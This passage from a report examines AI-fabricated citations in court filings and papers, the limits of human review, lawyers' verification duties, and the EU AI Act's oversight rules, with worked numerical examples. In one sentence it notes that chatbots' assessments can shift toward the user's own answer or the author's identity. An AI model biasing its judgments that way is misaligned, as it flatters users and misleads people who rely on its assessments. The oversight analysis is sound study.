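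The trend in these cases is also uncertain. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the fall largely to better AI. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But he keeps finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his list at about 712 entries at the end of December 2025. The list now has 2,334 cases, including 1,390 from 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. About a quarter of those 944 therefore seem to have been added after 2025 ended, and the counts for the latest quarters may also rise as he finds more decisions.

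The legal data company Vaquill counted 14 such entries for US lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October. The increase may reflect more lawyers using AI, more judges looking for its mistakes, or both.

Scientific papers allow a better estimate because researchers can check every reference in a large collection. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. That is about one in 755 of all the references examined, but the collection includes earlier years, so the rate for 2025 must have been higher. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references.

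Court records also seldom show whether people who failed to check their work were overconfident, in a hurry or indifferent to it. The Lexos drafter could not say whether he had believed the citations were already checked or had forgotten them. People facing sanctions may also give explanations that make them look better. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the errors came from AI. The Justice Department's investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

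### Which parts to review

A manager who cannot review everything might ask authors which parts they are least sure of and check only those. The illustration below shows how much this would help if authors judged their work as poorly as participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first study. Those participants got about 35% of their answers wrong, and their confidence had an AUC of 0.62.

Suppose that confidence in right items and confidence in wrong items follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal spread. An AUC of 0.62 means that the averages of the two curves are 0.43 standard deviations apart. The manager reviews every item with confidence below a cut-off c, measured in standard deviations from the average for wrong items:

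share of errors reviewed = Φ(c)

share of all items reviewed = 0.35 × Φ(c) + 0.65 × Φ(c − 0.43)

To review one third of all items, the manager must set c at about −0.16, which makes Φ(c) about 0.44. If the reviewer recognises every error in the items they see, reviewing the lowest-confidence third therefore finds about 44% of the errors, compared with 33% for a random third.

Suppose 100 items contain 35 errors. By reviewing the third that the authors felt least sure about, the manager would find about 15 errors, compared with about 12 in a random third. The 67 unreviewed items would still contain about 20 errors, so 30% of the work that the authors felt surest about would be wrong. To find 90% of the errors, the manager would have to review about 84% of the items. With an AUC of 0.77, like Anna's in the earlier example, the least confident third would contain about 58% of the errors.

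Confidence can help reviewers decide what to check first, but it is a poor reason to exempt anything from review. Professionals may be better at spotting their own doubtful work than people taking a law-school test are. Confidence ratings are also hard to compare between authors, because a cautious author's 70% may mean the same as a bold author's 90%. If a manager reviewed everyone's least confident work first, the cautious authors would get most of the scrutiny.

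### Why two checks can miss the same errors

In many organisations, the author checks a document and then gives it to a reviewer. In an illustration with invented rates, a set of documents contains 100 errors. The author catches 60% of them, leaving 40, and the reviewer catches 50% of those, leaving 20. If polished text makes both people trust the work more and halves their catch rates to 30% and 25%, the author leaves 70 errors and the reviewer leaves about 52, more than two and a half times as many as before.

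This calculation assumes that the errors the author missed are no harder for the reviewer to catch than the rest, but they are probably harder. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are obvious and 50 are subtle. The author catches all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, which is still 60 in total. The reviewer would catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones in an unchecked document, which is still 50% overall. But the 40 errors that reach the reviewer are all subtle, so the reviewer catches only 8 and leaves 32 instead of 20.

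A second reviewer helps most when they look for different things than the author did or use different evidence. Someone who rereads a brief for tone and logic will tend to miss an invented quotation, just as its author did. Opening the cited case would usually reveal the error.

### Practices that researchers have tested, and others that follow from the evidence

Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues tested having people judge before seeing the AI's answer, with mixed results. The practice is also hard to apply to a long report, since the reviewer cannot write their own version first. Before reading it, though, they can note what they expect it to conclude and which sources it should cite.

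The recommendation to hide the author's confidence from the reviewer is only an inference from related research. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers worded with more certainty, and a note such as "I have checked this carefully" might influence a reviewer in the same way. A manager can still use the author's doubts to decide what to review first, as long as the reviewer doesn't see them.

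**Random audits** would let an organisation estimate its error rate, which Charlotin's list cannot do. The case for them rests on sampling theory rather than on trials showing that they improve AI-assisted work. If 5% of a firm's citations were wrong, 60 citations chosen at random would all be correct only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A firm that checks 60 and finds no errors can therefore be fairly sure that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. The sample has to include work by trusted authors and work that looks finished.

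**Planting errors** would show how many mistakes reviewers catch. Researchers have measured people's performance this way, as Qazi and colleagues did with physicians, but the method's value as a routine workplace practice is inferred. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 12 of them, along with 30 real ones. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, the reviewers catch about 60% of both, so the document probably had about 50 real errors, of which about 20 remain. The manager must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the document goes out.

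**Checking sources** is the most obvious lesson from the legal cases, though it too is inferred rather than tested in an experiment. Hicks distinguishes checks by the mistakes they catch. A citation search shows whether a case exists, but only careful reading shows whether it supports the argument. A citator, a service that tracks later rulings, shows whether another court has overturned it. Spotting an argument that harms the client requires knowing both the client and the case. In the Lexos brief, a search for each citation would probably have flagged only two of the 11 problem passages, because the other nine cited real cases at their correct locations.

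Professionals who use specialist AI tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer tools may hallucinate less.

**Using a different chatbot as the judge** is another inference. Studies by Everett and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain found that a chatbot's assessment can change with the user's own answer or with who wrote the work. A writer who asks for an assessment in the same conversation gives the chatbot both cues. A different model in a new conversation, with no note about who wrote the draft, would avoid them, but it could still make the same mistake. All three newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried got the same film question wrong.

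| Practice | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Reduce anchoring on the AI | Tested, with mixed results |
| Hide the author's confidence from the reviewer | Keep the author's certainty from spreading | Inferred |
| Audit random items | Measure the error rate and find confident mistakes | Inferred |
| Plant errors | Measure how many errors reviewers catch | Tested as a research method, inferred as a workplace practice |
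| Open the cited sources | Find invented or misreported evidence | Inferred from documented failures |
| Use a different chatbot as judge | Avoid bias towards the existing draft | Inferred |

In their October 2026 review, Riva and colleagues similarly present their advice for organisations as proposals to validate, not as established practice.

### Lawyers' duty to verify

US lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The Kansas court applied an objective standard, so a lawyer can break the rule while sincerely believing that the brief is correct.

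Professional bodies have explained how existing duties apply to AI. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI, and supervisors to make sure people are trained and follow the rules. Texas guidance from 2025 tells lawyers to always verify the accuracy of AI responses. California's 2023 guidance lets lawyers use AI output as a starting point, but they must scrutinise it and may not delegate their professional judgment to AI. The American Bar Association allows lighter checks on some work, since it says, as quoted by Vaquill, that the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task.

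Courts have responded to violations in different ways. In August 2026, Choe-Groves (2026), a US federal judge, declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous AI-drafted arguments without properly reviewing them, citing the circumstances and the lawyer's recognition that the matter was serious. Other lawyers have been punished partly for their conduct afterward. In a case that Vaquill describes, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Such decisions give lawyers a reason to admit mistakes promptly, which matters because reviewers will not catch every one.

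### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and decide to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as the possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much.

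The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and some that help judges research and interpret the law. It would not normally cover a lawyer's or consultant's use of a general chatbot to draft a document.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should therefore check the current text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

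For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biological features, Article 14 also requires, with certain exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is better than having one person approve another's conclusion, but if both reviewers first see the same high-confidence match, they may make the same mistake.

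### Whether "human review" clauses work

A clause requiring human review may establish who is responsible without ensuring that anyone finds the errors. Five people were responsible for the Lexos brief, and two of them never opened it. The Delaware firm's policy specified the right kind of reviewer, but the brief still reached the court with invented law in it.

Telling reviewers about automation bias is probably not enough. The physicians trained in AI in Qazi and colleagues' study still followed planted errors, and the Delaware lawyer taught other people about AI. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers continue to file invented cases despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses on the subject. Training may still help, since nobody knows how many errors trained lawyers avoided.

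Banning AI has similar limits. The law firm that employed three of the Lexos signers prohibited AI for drafting court documents, but the drafter worked elsewhere. The firm's lawyers argued that the ban gave them no reason to suspect his work. The court ordered the lead attorney to introduce procedures to ensure accurate citations. It also rejected the drafter's promise never to use AI to find case law again, because the promise did not address how he would verify sources.

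A more useful clause would specify what counts as a review. It could require a named person to open every cited source, compare each quotation with the original and record the result. Will asked for this kind of detail in the Delaware case, including what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used and whether a lawyer had verified the cited text. An organisation could then plant errors to test whether its reviewers catch them.

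Reviewers also need time and skill, and relying on AI may weaken their skill. Riva and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who regularly used an AI system, not an LLM, to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study could not establish that the AI caused the decline. If it did, an organisation that relies on human reviewers would have to give them regular practice without AI.

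### When checking costs more than it saves

Reading every source takes time, and its value falls as models make fewer mistakes. An organisation can estimate the net benefit of a check as:

net benefit = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error − cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes per document and catches half the errors, and each missed error takes 5 hours to fix. If 10% of documents contain an error, the check saves an average of 15 minutes per document, which is more than the 10 it takes. If a better model reduces the error rate to 1%, the check saves only 1.5 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. The break-even error rate is about 7%, but it would fall to about 0.7% if each missed error took 50 hours to fix.

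Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. If an AI gets 980 of 1,000 items right, and a reviewer corrects half of the 20 errors but wrongly changes 2% of the right answers, the reviewer fixes 10 errors and adds about 20. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and caused losses mainly in decision tasks. As models become more accurate than reviewers, letting reviewers change any answer could therefore lower quality.

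Charlotin's view that invented citations are mostly a technical problem supports lighter checking for that kind of error. But the mistakes that remain may be harder to find. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on rulings that courts had set aside. An automatic citation search would miss these mistakes, and a lawyer might need hours to find them.

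How much work checking takes also depends on how an organisation does it. Software can look up every citation with little effort, while people read a random sample of the sources in routine work and all of them when a mistake could lose someone a case or money, or harm their health. Managers could also use the sample to judge when errors have become rare enough to justify reading fewer sources. If they instead cut back because the documents look better, they will be relying on the same impression that misled the Lexos brief's local counsel.
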